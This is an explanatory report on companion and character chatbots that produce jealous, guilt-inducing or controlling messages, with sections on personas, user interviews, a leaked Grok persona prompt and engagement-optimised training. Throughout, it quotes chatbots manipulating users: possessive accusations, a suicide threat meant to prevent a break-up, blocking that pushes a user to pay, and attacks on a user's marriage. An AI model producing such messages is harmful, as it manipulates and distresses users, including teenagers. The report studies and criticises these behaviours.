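# Character chatbots that act jealous, guilt-inducing or controlling, and whether they manipulate their users

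## What is a character chatbot, and in what sense can it be jealous?

A character chatbot is a computer program that talks with people as a named character with a personality, such as a boyfriend, a vampire or a detective from a novel. A large language model, the kind of software that runs ChatGPT, generates the character's lines. Some people use these chatbots to play out stories, and others use them for company. A growing number of firms sell companion apps, which offer an ongoing friendship or romance with one or more characters. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) reports that there were 16 active companion apps in 2022 and 337 in July 2025.

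Some of these characters produce messages that would sound jealous, hurt or controlling from a human partner. For example, a character may sulk when the user mentions a friend, or respond to "goodnight" by asking why the user always leaves. They do this partly because of text that somebody wrote for the model in advance.

### How a persona works

A language model takes a stretch of text, computes how likely each possible next token is (a token is a word or a piece of one), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. To make the model play a character, an app puts a system prompt and a persona before the conversation. The system prompt holds standing instructions that the user usually never sees, and the persona is a written description of the character. Each time the user sends a message, the app joins the system prompt, the persona and the conversation so far into one text, and the model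 continues it with the character's next line.

Character.AI, founded in 2021 by two former Google engineers, lets any user write a persona by filling in a form. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai et al., 2026) lists the form's text fields and their limits. Here they are with entries for an invented character, Rowan.

| Field | Limit (characters) | Entry for Rowan |
|---|---|---|
| Name (required) | 20 | Rowan |
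| Tagline | 50 | Your boyfriend of two years |
| Description | 500 | Rowan, 27, bakes bread on the night shift. Warm, teasing, remembers small things. |
| Greeting (required) | 4,096 | Rowan looks up from the sofa. "There you are. How was work?" |
| Definition | 32,000 | Rowan lives with the user. He talks in short sentences. He gets jealous easily. |

Suppose the user types that they are having dinner with Sam on Friday. Without the last sentence of the definition, a likely reply is something like "Nice, you haven't seen Sam in ages. Bring me back some dumplings." With it, the reply might be "Sam again? That's twice this month. No, go. Have fun." The model and the user's message are the same in both cases. Only that four-word sentence differs, and the user may never have read it.

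Those four words make the model more likely to write what a jealous boyfriend would say in a story. A second reply to the same message would be different, and might not include any sulking. The persona doesn't mention Sam or specify what Rowan does when he is jealous, so the model fills that in. "He gets jealous easily but laughs at himself for it" would lead to a different kind of reply.

A line describing a character as jealous would reach the model from any field in the form used to create the character. Kieserman and colleagues tested this by making 40 copies of one character, each with its age in a single field (tagline, description, greeting or definition), and asking each copy how old it was. Thirty-nine gave the right age and one refused to answer. They then made 50 more copies with conflicting ages in different fields. No field consistently determined the answer, and the more contradictions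 a copy contained, the more often it gave an age that appeared nowhere in the form. The test used ages, not temperaments, but it suggests that a character whose tagline is "easygoing" and whose definition is "jealous" could act either way.

According to the documentation for SillyTavern, a program for chatting with characters, the greeting "sets exactly how and in what style the character will communicate". That makes sense, because the greeting is the first sample of the character's speech that the model has to continue. If Rowan's greeting has him waiting up at midnight and asking where the user has been, the scene is jealous before the user has typed anything.

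A persona also lasts longer than most of what the user types. A model can only take in a limited amount of text at once, so in a long chat the oldest messages eventually drop out. *The Basics*, a help page from another character platform, JanitorAI, says that the personality, the scenario, the chat memory and the user's own persona (a description users give of themselves) stay in place for the whole chat. It advises creators to keep their characters under 2,500 of these permanent tokens. So at the five-hundredth message, the model's input still includes "He gets jealous easily", but it may no longer include a request from the tenth message that Rowan stop sulking, unless the app has saved it.

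With stored memory, the app keeps short notes from earlier chats and adds them to the text the model receives, so Sam's name can come up again months later. Rauh and colleagues recorded a claim of "infinite" memory among the misleading statements they found in companion apps.

Companion apps also send messages that nobody asked for. The app's software triggers a notification under the character's name, so a message such as "I waited for you all day" can arrive even though the model wasn't waiting between chats. In tests, Rauh and colleagues saw apps express worry when the user had been away, and one of them, Linky, sent dozens of notifications a day. Replika goes further with a "diary" of what the character supposedly did and thought in the user's absence.

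### Companion apps, character platforms and general assistants

Replika is the clearest example of an app with one customised companion. A new user answers a long survey about their wishes and mental health, then gets a single character, shown as an animated figure in a room the user can decorate. Nomi also starts with a one-to-one relationship, though subscribers can create extra companions.

On a character platform, users chat with characters that other users have written. The largest is Character.AI, with over 20 million active users and 18 million characters, according to Kieserman and colleagues. Use is extremely uneven. In their collection of 5.8 million characters, the median character had taken part in 733 message exchanges across all its users, while the median among the 1,468 most popular was about 28.8 million. One line about jealousy, written by a stranger, can therefore shape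 an enormous number of conversations. The form for creating a character also has a checkbox that keeps the definition private. If it is ticked, people chatting with the character can't look up why it behaves as it does.

Many products fall in between. Paradot first gives users a character of their own, then steers them towards other people's characters. HiWaifu and Linky are mostly marketplaces labelled as companion apps.

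General assistants such as ChatGPT have no built-in romantic partner, but some people write a persona themselves and ask the assistant to play it as their partner. A few assistants now also come with ready-made characters, such as Ani in xAI's Grok. The type of product affects who wrote the persona's jealous line, if it has one. On Replika, the line would come from some mixture of the company's text and the user's settings. On Character.AI it would usually be another user's work, and with a plain assistant it would come from the user's own request.

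### How many people use them

Survey estimates range from 4% to 72%, and much of that spread comes from differences in who was surveyed and what they were asked. The figures cover companion chatbots or chatbots in general, not jealous characters specifically.

At the low end, Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that, of 5,119 American adults surveyed in February 2026, about half used chatbots, 10% used them for emotional support or advice, 4% used them for companionship, and 3% used Character.AI. Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) puts companionship use at 7% among adults under 30 and 1% among those 65 and over.

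*Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (Faverio and Sidoti, 2025) found that 64% of American teenagers used chatbots and 9% used Character.AI. Character.AI use was 14% in households earning under $75,000 a year and 7% in richer ones. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), based on the same survey of 1,458 teenagers, reports that 16% had used chatbots for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. The interviews ended on 9 October 2025. Later that month, according to the investor-research firm Sacra, Character.AI announced a ban on under-18s from 25 November, so the 9% figure for Character.AI is probably out of date.

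The 72% comes from *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), a survey of 1,060 American teenagers by the children's media nonprofit Common Sense Media. It is the share who had ever used an "AI companion"; 52% used one at least a few times a month. But the survey's definition included ChatGPT or Claude when a teenager used them as a companion, and Rauh and colleagues note that only 33% of the same teenagers used AI companions for social purposes such as friendship, romance, role-play or practising conversation.

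Gault's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, including the United States, of whom 33% had used AI as a companion. Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports that nearly half of American 9- to 12-year-olds had used a chatbot or companion, though that figure counts homework help as well as virtual girlfriends.

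Even the same people describe their chatbot use differently depending on how researchers ask. For *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. Only 11.8% picked companionship as their main reason for using it, but 51% wrote something like "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner" when asked to describe the relationship in their own words. A subset of 237 people donated their chat logs, and romantic or intimate role-play appeared in 68% of the logged sessions.

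Pew's figures, a few per cent of American adults and roughly one teenager in ten before the ban, are the better guide to how many people use character chatbots in the narrow sense. The larger figures reflect real use, but a fair part of it is people talking to ChatGPT about their problems. Zhang's results suggest that a question about "companionship" misses many people who are, in practice, flirting with a chatbot.

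### How the apps earn money

Every reply costs money to compute. Sacra estimates that Character.AI spends millions of dollars a month running its models. The company covers part of this with subscriptions and has been testing adverts in its social feed.

In November 2025, Rauh and colleagues examined how five popular apps (Replika, Nomi, Paradot, HiWaifu and Linky) sell to their users, first by signing up as a new user and then by paying. All five use an in-app currency, which makes real prices harder to see. HiWaifu plays an unskippable full-screen video advert every time a chat opens, and it lists some features as free although the fine print sets limits on them. Linky lets users gamble currency on random card draws. Replika, Linky and Paradot give users currency for logging in each day. They also score the "relationship" in levels, with rewards such as greater "intimacy" at higher levels.

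Some apps use the character to sell upgrades. When Paradot users learn that the character is forming memories and click to see them, the app first pitches an upgrade. Replika shows the companion's figure behind the subscription screen.

An app that shows an advert at the start of each chat earns more when people open more chats. A company that charges a flat subscription earns more when subscribers renew, but those who chat longer cost it more to serve. Either way, the company does better if people find it hard to leave. That gives it a motive to build in guilt and jealousy, but is far from proof that any company did so.

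### Jealousy, guilt and control as outputs

When we call Rowan's "Sam again?" jealous, we are describing the text, as we would with a line in a play. Whether a language model could feel anything is disputed, but the question of manipulation doesn't depend on the answer. A man who fakes jealousy to keep his girlfriend at home puts the same pressure on her as a man who means it. The user's beliefs can matter, though. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research in which Replika users saw their chatbot as a partner with emotional needs and came to feel obligations towards it. A guilt-inducing message presumably works better on someone who sees a chatbot that way.

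A chatbot's output is jealous when it presents the character as hurt, anxious or angry because the user is giving attention to a rival, such as a friend, a spouse or another chatbot. An example is "I'll admit I'm a bit jealous of Sam." The output becomes possessive when it presents that attention as a wrong done to the character, as in "You're mine, and you went to dinner with him."

A guilt appeal is a message implying that the user hurts the character by leaving or by wanting something else. Guilt appeals often appear in exit messages, the chatbot's replies when a user says goodbye. When Rauh and colleagues told Nomi that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app, the reply included "Wait, please don't go! I value our friendship and would miss you deeply". This is a guilt appeal without jealousy, because it doesn't involve a rival.

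Controlling output sets rules for the user, demands reports or threatens penalties. For example, Rowan might insist on a photo of the restaurant and give one-word answers for the rest of the evening if he doesn't get it. Among people, coercive control means a sustained pattern of isolation, monitoring and rule-setting that limits a partner's freedom. One bossy message falls far short of that, and Rowan can't physically keep the user at home, but the app can repeat the same demand every day for a year.

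A single message can express jealousy, induce guilt and try to control the user, and researchers don't always separate these behaviors. When Kieserman and colleagues sorted Character.AI personas, they used one category, "unhealthy attachment", for characters whose creators had described them as jealous, obsessive, overprotective, possessive, controlling or manipulative. It includes the yandere, a character type from Japanese fiction whose love is obsessive and often violent, and a boyfriend who "Never lets you leave the apartment". The size of the category therefore doesn't show how many of the characters are jealous and how many are controlling. The category is also based only on what creators wrote. Kieserman and colleagues point out that a persona shows how its creator wanted the chatbot to behave, and that finding out how it does behave requires reading the conversations.

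## What do jealous, guilt-inducing and controlling chatbots say and do?

The most detailed account of these behaviours is *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026), which reports on interviews with 16 people who had a romantic relationship with a chatbot when they were about 18 to 25. Three used Character.AI, three used ChatGPT, and the rest used products such as Replika, Kindroid, Grok and Maoxiang. Ten of the relationships were still going on. After an interview of about an hour, 13 of the 16 shared screenshots of their chats, which they chose in response to prompts such as "a bedtime conversation".

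Chen and Hiniker's study of sixteen people can show that a behaviour happens and how it feels to users, but not how common it is. They recruited on Reddit, Discord and the Chinese social network RedNote, and also wrote to people who had posted publicly about their AI relationships. Those people may use chatbots more heavily than most users, or may have had more to tell. The participants chose which parts of their chats to show, and some may have left out whatever embarrassed them.

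The paper also rarely gives the persona or the messages that led up to a reply, so it's hard to tell whether a character turned jealous unprompted or the user had steered it that way, perhaps without noticing. Chen and Hiniker conclude that AI companions "are designed to hold onto their users", but interviews with users can't establish what a company intended.

The paper's cases of jealousy come from three women, whom Chen and Hiniker identify only as participants 8, 12 and 16. Most of the paper is about other things, such as flattery, sexual messages and endless follow-up questions.

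### Jealousy of a human partner

Participant 16, aged 21, had been with a Character.AI character for between six months and a year, and also had a human boyfriend. When she mentioned him, the character replied, "Oh, why do you have another man?" and became suspicious. So she started calling him "my boy best friend" instead, and the character responded a little more positively.

Later, when she travelled to her boyfriend's city, the character sent notifications to her phone. In one, it asked where she was. In another, it asked "why are you with a person and not me right now?" and what he did for her. In a third, it said "I could be better." She called this a "very masculine, protective response" and said she "wasn't a very big fan of that", though she was still in the relationship when Chen and Hiniker spoke to her. She shared no screenshots, so these are the messages as she remembered them.

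A user can end a jealous scene in a story by closing the app, but these notifications reached this user while she was away visiting the rival.

Other reports of jealousy are milder. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) cites a Reddit thread titled "Does your Replika get possessive of you?", in which one user wrote that the character "prefers I don't date anyone else but him". *Technically Love* (2026), an analysis of Reddit posts about romance with AI, has a group of 181 posts on unwanted or unexpected behaviour in these relationships. The group isn't limited to jealousy, but its sample post is about a Replika that professed love and was "acting jealous".

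A chatbot can also disparage a rival without sounding hurt. In 2023 the reporter Kevin Roose told Microsoft's Bing chatbot that he was happily married and had just had a lovely Valentine's Day dinner with his wife. In the shortened transcript that Knox and colleagues reprint, the chatbot answered that the dinner had been boring and the marriage was loveless, and added, "You're not in love, because you're not with me." Bing was a search assistant, so this kind of output isn't limited to companion apps.

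Researchers have also prompted possessive replies on purpose. In *Kids and teens under 18 shouldn’t use AI companion apps*, Duffy describes tests of Character.AI, Replika and Nomi by Common Sense Media and Stanford University. A tester asked a Nomi character whether being with a real boyfriend counted as being unfaithful to it. The character replied that "being with someone else would be a betrayal of that promise". This reply is fully possessive, but the question strongly invited it. The test shows that Nomi didn't block such a reply, which is a weaker finding than in participant 16's case, where the character brought up the grievance itself.

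### Accusations of infidelity

Participant 12, aged 20, had been with a character on Maoxiang for more than a year. In one conversation, the character played a professor giving a lecture and she played a student trying to follow it. He became fixated on a male student sitting next to her and accused her of being unfaithful, and she had to explain herself over and over. She felt he was "being completely unreasonable".

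The classmate seems to have existed only in the story, and Chen and Hiniker don't say who added him. If the chatbot did, it invented both the rival and the accusation of an affair, which participant 12 spent the evening denying. The researchers call the episode "baiting", meaning that the chatbot started an argument which the user then felt obliged to settle.

Some chatbots make the user jealous instead, by confessing to cheating. *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (2024), a study of conversation excerpts posted by Replika users, includes cases in which Replika told users that it had a crush on someone else or had slept with others. One user wrote, "My Replika cheated on me and she liked it."

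### Rules about clothes and time

Participant 8, also 21, had the worst experience of the three. Another user had created her Character.AI boyfriend, basing him on a character from a book who had a mental illness. She didn't know the book, and at first he seemed like a gentleman. In the story, he took her to a playground and told her that she was the most important person in his life and that he wanted to spend the rest of his time with her. He also brought home earrings and shoes for her.

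As the relationship went on, he began to tell her "You look like an idiot" or "You're overreacting." One day she told him she was going to wear a dress to a party. "No, don't put on this dress," he answered. He said it didn't look good, that she should change, and that she was going to "attract some viewers". Chen and Hiniker don't report whether she changed her clothes or went to the party.

Eventually she couldn't stand the chatbot's possessiveness and wanted to break up. It replied, "Please don't leave me... If you leave me, I'm gonna kill myself." She said this scared her a lot because, "although it's not a real person", suicide is not a light topic. The relationship ended after three to six months, and she is now afraid to try another with an AI.

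The book probably explains a good deal of this, but she had no reason to expect it from the man she first met.

Other controlling messages concern the user's time. In one of the Replika excerpts, a user asks whether to leave work early, and the chatbot says yes, "because you want to spend more time with me". The study classes this as control, which it defines as behaving coercively or openly claiming dominance. It classes jealousy about a user's human relationships as manipulation, along with attempts to get the user to buy things in the app. Of 10,314 harmful instances, it counted 639 as control and 365 as manipulation, with no separate figure for jealousy. The control category is broad enough to include the leave-work message, which could be a joke when read without its context.

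Some messages can influence how users see other people. When a tester told a Replika character that friends thought the two of them talked too much, it advised against letting "what others think dictate how much we talk, okay?" Participant 10, a 23-year-old who used the app BIMOBIMO, told her chatbot companion that her parents didn't want her to go to a concert. He said they might not understand how precious it was to her, and promised to stay by her side even if other people didn't understand her. A kind friend might say the same, and he didn't ask her to see less of her parents. But a user who hears this after every family argument could easily come to think that only the chatbot is on her side.

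### Demands for reassurance, and guilt

Participant 12's companion also asked for a lot of reassurance. When she woke up, said good morning and told him she loved him, he would ask again and again whether she really did or was only there because he met some need of hers. "I kept swearing—but he just wouldn't believe me," she said.

She thought this was because a companion's sense of time depends almost entirely on its conversations with the user, so it might fear being ignored and feel "alive" only while they were talking. She also suspected that its unprompted messages were partly the platform nudging her to chat, but she still felt responsible for him.

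Participant 15, a 24-year-old man, got a similar message from ChatGPT. He had said he was tired of studying and asked how it was doing. It answered that his remark had made it wonder whether he would stop talking to it once he got busy or his life improved. He asked why it was concerned about that, so in two messages the conversation had moved from his tiredness to the chatbot's supposed worries.

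Both cases are evidence about guilt, not jealousy, as are two results from the Common Sense Media tests. One Character.AI character told a tester, "It's like you don't even care that I have my own personality and thoughts." Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025) reports that another questioned whether a user posing as a 17-year-old really cared about it, then responded to the answer with disbelief.

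An affectionate goodbye can also make a user feel guilty. Participant 14 decided to delete Replika after an exam because she no longer needed its support. She said the farewell conversation "made me second-guess everything". When she logged in again several years later for the study, the character told her it had missed her. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) describes research that sorts such exit messages into six tactics.

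### Blocking, and the bill for making up

When participant 10 argued with her companion on BIMOBIMO, he would angrily block her, and she had to work to win him back. The app gave her a limited number of free messages a day. "But when you're arguing, you'll use up your limits really fast," she said, and then she had to pay for more.

Suppose an app allows 50 free messages a day. A chat about dinner might take 15, but a quarrel made up of messages like "I'm sorry", "Please answer me" and "What did I do?" can use all 50 in ten minutes. The user then reaches the limit when stopping feels worst, and has to either pay or go to bed with the argument unresolved.

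Chen and Hiniker treat this as a link between drama and revenue, and in participant 10's case the drama did lead to revenue. We can't tell from her account whether anybody planned it. It could happen without a plan, because a daily limit makes any long conversation cost money and a model that imitates boyfriends who sulk will sometimes do the same. A company could also notice that arguments lead users to buy messages and decide not to change the chatbot. Chen and Hiniker don't report what the arguments were about, so her case is evidence of punishment by withdrawal, whether or not jealousy started it.

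### How close is this to coercive control?

A partner who objects to your clothes, asks where you are and threatens suicide when you leave sounds abusive. The UK Government's *Controlling or coercive behaviour* (2023), guidance on a criminal offence in England and Wales, lists many things such partners do. The offence concerns how one person treats another, so the list is useful here only for comparison.

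| Behaviour in the guidance | Nearest chatbot case | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Dictating what the victim wears | Participant 8's companion told her to change her dress | He couldn't see the dress or stop her at the door |
| Making the victim account for their time | Notifications asked participant 16 where she was | She could ignore them or make up an answer |
| Punishing the victim for breaking rules | Participant 10's companion blocked her | She lost access to a chatbot, not to money or medicine |
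| Isolating the victim from friends and family | Replika told a tester not to let others decide how much they talked | It couldn't intercept calls or turn visitors away |
| Making threats that frighten the victim | Participant 8's companion threatened suicide | There was nobody who could die |
| Physical intimidation and violence | None | A chatbot has no body |

A case study in the guidance shows how large these differences can be, because it describes acts that no chatbot in these studies could carry out. Ewa, who often needs a wheelchair after a car accident, lives with Piotr. When he is unhappy with the housework, he hides her medication. Some days he takes her wheelchair to work so that she can't leave the house.

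Leaving a chatbot is also different from leaving an abuser. Victims of coercive control may stay because they need the housing or money, share children with the abuser, or expect him to become more dangerous if they go. A chatbot user can delete the app in seconds, though some find this hard to do. Participant 7 wanted to quit Kindroid but couldn't stick to it because the characters' moving faces seemed so alive. Still, something he liked drew him back, whereas Ewa stays because she is trapped.

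A chatbot also has much less information than a jealous human partner. Participant 16 could pass her boyfriend off as a "boy best friend" because the character depended on what she told it, whereas a human partner might have gone through her phone.

Coercive control doesn't require violence. Under the guidance, the behaviour must happen repeatedly and have a serious effect on the victim. That effect can be either fear of violence on at least two occasions or serious alarm or distress that substantially disrupts the victim's daily life. Examples include changing how they socialise, having to report back and living in fear of punishment. A chatbot's messages could in principle cause any of these.

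Chen and Hiniker's participants describe fear, self-censorship and placating, which people who live with a controlling partner would recognise. A threat frightened participant 8 even though she knew it came from software. Participant 16 hid her boyfriend's status to avoid conflict. Participant 12 swore her love every morning, and participant 10 used her messages to make up.

The participants don't describe these habits taking over the rest of their lives. Participant 16 changed what she told the character but still went to see her boyfriend. Participant 8's fear has led her to avoid AI relationships, the opposite of what a controlling partner wants. Nobody whom Chen and Hiniker quote gave up a friend or an outing to avoid a scene, although it's unclear whether participant 8 gave up the party for that reason. Knox and colleagues suggest, as a hypothesis for others to test, that users may cut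 back on social activities to avoid a jealous reply. These interviews don't confirm it.

Within the chat, the chatbots do behave like a controlling partner, but the likeness is mostly unproven beyond it. Participant 8's case comes closest to the full pattern. Her chatbot was charming at first, then insulted her, set a rule about clothes and made a threat. Even in her case, it isn't clear who the controlling partner would be. The guidance puts the perpetrator's desire for power at the centre of the abuse, and the possible perpetrators here are a language model, the stranger who wrote the persona and the company that ran them both.

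### What would a better companion do?

Chen and Hiniker class these behaviours, along with flattery and constant follow-up questions, as "relationship-based deceptive patterns", meaning designs that exploit people's impulse to build and maintain relationships in ways that benefit the product and not the user.

1. **Let users leave.** A companion shouldn't resist a break-up, and one that threatens suicide needs safety measures to stop it from abusing its user. It could even show what accepting the end of a relationship gracefully looks like.
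2. **Match the user's level of intimacy.** Chen and Hiniker draw on social penetration theory, which holds that people get closer by noticing how much the other person opens up or pulls back and adjusting to it. A companion should do the same, where many now push for more.
3. **Copy healthy relationships.** Loving partners don't end every remark with a question. They respect boundaries, have sex only with consent and leave each other room for a life outside the relationship.

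The first of these rules is the easiest to defend, because it's hard to think of a user who benefits when a chatbot threatens suicide without warning. On Character.AI, though, the company would have to enforce the rule on personas that users wrote, including ones designed to be unstable.

The other two are vaguer, and it isn't always clear which messages they would rule out. Knox and colleagues give a model reply for a user who is going out: "Enjoy your time with friends! I'll be here when you get back." When participant 15 left for school, ChatGPT told him to enjoy his day and said it wanted to hear that night how it went. Chen and Hiniker classify this as "endless coaxing", though the two messages are nearly the same. One of them might be worse if it came every day, or if the user suffered for forgetting to report back, but a designer couldn't tell that from the wording.

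Chen and Hiniker haven't tested whether their three changes would help, and none of the changes deals with the limit on free messages. A BIMOBIMO boyfriend chatbot that never blocked anyone would have spared participant 10 the quarrels, but it could still have kept her talking until she ran out of free messages and had to pay.

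## Where does the behaviour come from?

A companion chatbot may act jealous of a user's friend because the company instructed it to, because another user wrote the character that way, because the model learned the pattern from novels and forums, or because training rewarded replies that kept people talking. Several of these causes can contribute to the same message.

The evidence for these explanations is uneven. One leaked prompt and one famous conversation from 2023 involve jealousy directly. The training experiments measured engagement or approval in general, and none tested for jealousy.

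### The company writes it

In July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI added animated characters to its Grok app for paying subscribers. The best known is Ani, a 22-year-old blonde in a short black dress who flirts by voice. A copy of her instructions, posted online as *xAI Ani System Prompt*, describes her as someone who loves small dogs, gives cute things epic names and prefers quiet nights to crowded parties. It also includes the lines "You are EXTREMELY JEALOUS. If you feel jealous you shout expletives!!!" and describes her as possessive, in a codependent relationship with the user and expecting "UNDIVIDED ADORATION".

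If the copy of Ani's prompt is genuine, it is the clearest known case of a company instructing a chatbot to be jealous. It specifies what she expects, how strongly she feels and how she should react, while Rowan's definition, "He gets jealous easily", leaves his reaction up to the model.

Ani's instructions also contradict each other. In one place she chats as if she has just met the user, and in another she is already a girlfriend who is "CRAZY IN LOVE". One line has her answer rudeness coldly, with something like "Damn, okay", while another has her shout. Kieserman and colleagues found that characters with conflicting ages gave unpredictable answers, so Ani could well behave quite differently with different subscribers. The lines about jealousy are under a heading marked "DO NOT MENTION UNLESS ASKED", so Ani is less likely to bring them up herself.

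The copy's author does not say how they obtained it, but other reports support it. In the week of the launch, MediaPost's *xAI's Chatbot 'Companions' Raise Safety, Moderation Concerns* quoted several phrases as xAI's instructions, including "codependent" and "be explicit and initiate". The copy contains nearly identical wording. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that Grok's website was exposing the prompts behind its characters, including Ani's.

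The prompt is probably real, though the evidence for the line about jealousy is weaker. MediaPost calls Ani possessive without quoting that line. TechDevNotes, an unofficial wiki, describes her as "extremely jealous and possessive", but it may have taken this from the same leak.

Tests of the app are consistent with this. For Common Sense Media's *Grok and @grok on X* (2026), testers used Grok between November 2025 and January 2026 with accounts for ages 13 to 17. They found that its companions were possessive, compared themselves with users' real friends and presented themselves as more trustworthy than the people in a user's life. When a tester asked to talk "all night", the companion agreed at once. Grok has several companions, and the assessment doesn't attribute the possessiveness to Ani in particular.

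The testers also found that a character in this app doesn't always stick to its own persona. After long conversations, Good Rudi, a red panda meant for teenagers, started replying in the adult companions' voices and producing sexual content.

### Ani's affection score

xAI combined the character with a game. According to Common Sense Media, users raise their relationship level by spending time talking to a companion and doing things it "likes", and they unlock clothes for it by keeping up a "streak".

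The exact scoring is less certain, because two accounts of it conflict and neither comes from xAI. An anonymous reviewer who kept a 90-day diary for AI Companion Blog (2026) writes that each message to Ani scores between -10 and +15, and that the points add up to five levels. The *Complete Guide to Ani*, by the software vendor CyberLink, gives -10 and +15 as the limits of the whole score.

If the reviewer is right, a user who loses 10 points by offending Ani and gains 15 by making up ends up 5 points ahead. Quarrelling and making up would then earn the user more points than spending an evening away from the app.

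Because of the score, a user may lose progress towards the next level or a new outfit when Ani is upset, as well as a pleasant conversation. Only the conversation is lost when Rowan sulks. It is unclear whether mentioning a girlfriend lowers the score.

The published prompt contains no score, but it suggests how the app could connect one to her behaviour. It has slots for the time of day, her clothes and the background music, which the app presumably fills in. The English text has "a happy, curious voice" where the Chinese translation on the same page has a soft, relaxed one, so the translator seems to have worked from a different version. Perhaps the app changes the mood as the relationship level rises, though that is a guess.

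The score seems to be separate from Ani's memory. When the reviewer returned from a two-week break in April 2026, she was still at Level 5 but had forgotten three important things he had told her in March.

Some of this design probably comes from games. Ferra.ru's *Илон Маск потребовал у сотрудниц xAI внешность и голос* (2025), a Russian summary of a Wall Street Journal story, reports that Musk personally oversaw Ani's creation and that she behaves like a character in a Japanese dating simulator. These games often track a character's affection for the player as a number.

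The product around Ani has changed since then. *New Name, New Grok* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that the company, now called SpaceXAI, released a new model, Grok 4.5, in July 2026. *Grok Companion Mode 2026 Update* (AI Companion Blog, 2026) describes an Android version and a new male companion, Kai, who is more of a "chill friend". *The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think* (Bell, 2026) cites a report that sexual uses make up "well over half" of Grok's traffic, which gives the company a commercial reason to keep its romantic characters.

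These accounts go up to the middle of 2026, and none reproduces Ani's current prompt. The jealousy line may still be in the prompt in late 2026, or the company may have removed it long ago. Even with an unchanged prompt, Ani could behave differently on a newer model.

### A user writes it

On a character platform, jealous behaviour usually comes from the way another user designed the character. Users can sometimes expect it from the name, as with "possessive boyfriend", a Character.AI character that Knox and colleagues mention. The woman whose Character.AI boyfriend forbade her to wear a dress had no warning, because a stranger had based him on a book she hadn't read.

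Users can also cause a companion's jealousy themselves. Rauh and colleagues found apps that let users write a character's background story and even its "thoughts". Someone who writes "was cheated on in his last relationship" to give a character depth may be surprised when he gets jealous of other people in their life.

A user can make a character jealous without writing jealousy into its persona, because the model bases its replies on the conversation as well as the persona. Suppose the persona of a character called Rowan doesn't mention jealousy, and the user types, "Don't be jealous, but I'm seeing Sam on Friday." The model will probably play along with some mock sulking. That reply becomes part of the conversation, so the next time Sam comes up, the model has an example of a jealous Rowan to follow. After a month of this, the user may feel that Rowan became jealous on his own.

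Many apps also let users replace a reply with a new one. A user who keeps doing this until Rowan sulks has chosen the sulking, but a screenshot would show only the reply they kept.

### The model produces it unasked

A language model learns by predicting the next words in large amounts of text, including novels and online forums. Jealousy is common in both, partly because an easygoing partner gives a novelist little to write about and gives other people little reason to post on a relationship forum. A model trained on this text may therefore continue a scene involving a lover and a rival with a fight.

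Knox and colleagues suggest this as one cause of possessive companions, though they write only that such text is "presumably" plentiful in training data.

The best-known example is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, codenamed Sydney, which attacked Kevin Roose's marriage in February 2023. Microsoft had built a search assistant, so it's unlikely that anybody there had told it to do this.

The transcript that Knox and colleagues reprint also suggests why the chatbot sounded so obsessed. The chatbot told Roose that he wasn't happy because he wasn't in love, and that he wasn't in love because he wasn't with the chatbot. Each claim picks up the end of the one before, for several lines, until the chatbot asks, "Do you believe me? Do you trust me? Do you like me?" Language models tend to continue patterns in their own recent output, so after a few sentences like these, another is the likely continuation,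 and in a declaration of love such repetition reads as obsession.

Roose's earlier messages may have steered the chatbot, and the reprint leaves out most of them. It's also only one conversation with an early model, so we can't use it to estimate how often today's models do this without prompting.

A company can make dramatic replies more likely through the text it trains on. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how Chai Research built the chatbot for its app, where it plays friends, mentors and fictional characters. The researchers found that training on ordinary conversations led to "bland and uninteresting responses", so they used a model trained on novels and other literature. They don't report whether that model acted more jealous. If it did, the jealousy could have come from the company's choice of training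 text without anyone asking for it.

### Training rewards it

Chai Research then trained a second model to pick the replies that kept people talking. The method had three steps.

1. **Label old messages.** In the simplest version, a chatbot message counted as engaging if the user wrote back and as unengaging if the conversation ended there.
2. **Train a reward model.** This smaller model learned to estimate the chance that a given message would count as engaging, based on the conversation so far.
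3. **Choose among drafts.** Each time a user wrote, the chatbot produced four possible replies, and the app sent the one with the highest score.

Suppose a user tells Rowan, "I'm off to bed. Goodnight." Here are four drafts with invented scores.

| Draft reply | Estimated chance that the user writes back |
|---|---|
| Goodnight, sleep well. | 15% |
| Sweet dreams. Talk tomorrow. | 20% |
| Night! Good luck with the interview. | 30% |
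| Already? You stayed up till two for Sam. | 60% |

Suppose the chatbot drafts several messages and the app sends a jealous one. The user may write back because the message is funny or because they feel accused, but the reply gets the same label in both cases. The app can therefore choose jealous messages without anyone at the company thinking about jealousy. But it can only do so if the chatbot writes them, which depends on its persona and earlier training.

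Irvine and colleagues tested the method on the app's real users. Conversations with their best versions were up to 70% longer than conversations with the same chatbot without a reward model. In a 30-day experiment, they compared different goals for the reward model, including one based on whether users pressed the button for a new reply.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users still active on day 30 |
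|---|---|---|
| The user writes back | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a new reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Of the three goals, the one that made conversations longest was the worst at bringing people back. A jealous accusation may similarly get an immediate answer but put the user off the app. Users who dislike a sulky reply can also ask for another, and a reward model trained on those requests would learn to penalise sulking. A company that wants loyal users might therefore train jealousy out. Irvine and colleagues didn't examine which kinds of message their reward models favoured, so their results don't show whether this happens.

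There is some evidence that training a chatbot for engagement can produce a habit that nobody programmed. VoiceRank's summary of a sponsored podcast with Chai's founder describes a model that started ending every message with a question. This account is second-hand, and questions are easier to welcome than sulking, but Chen and Hiniker's participants complained of much the same habit in other apps.

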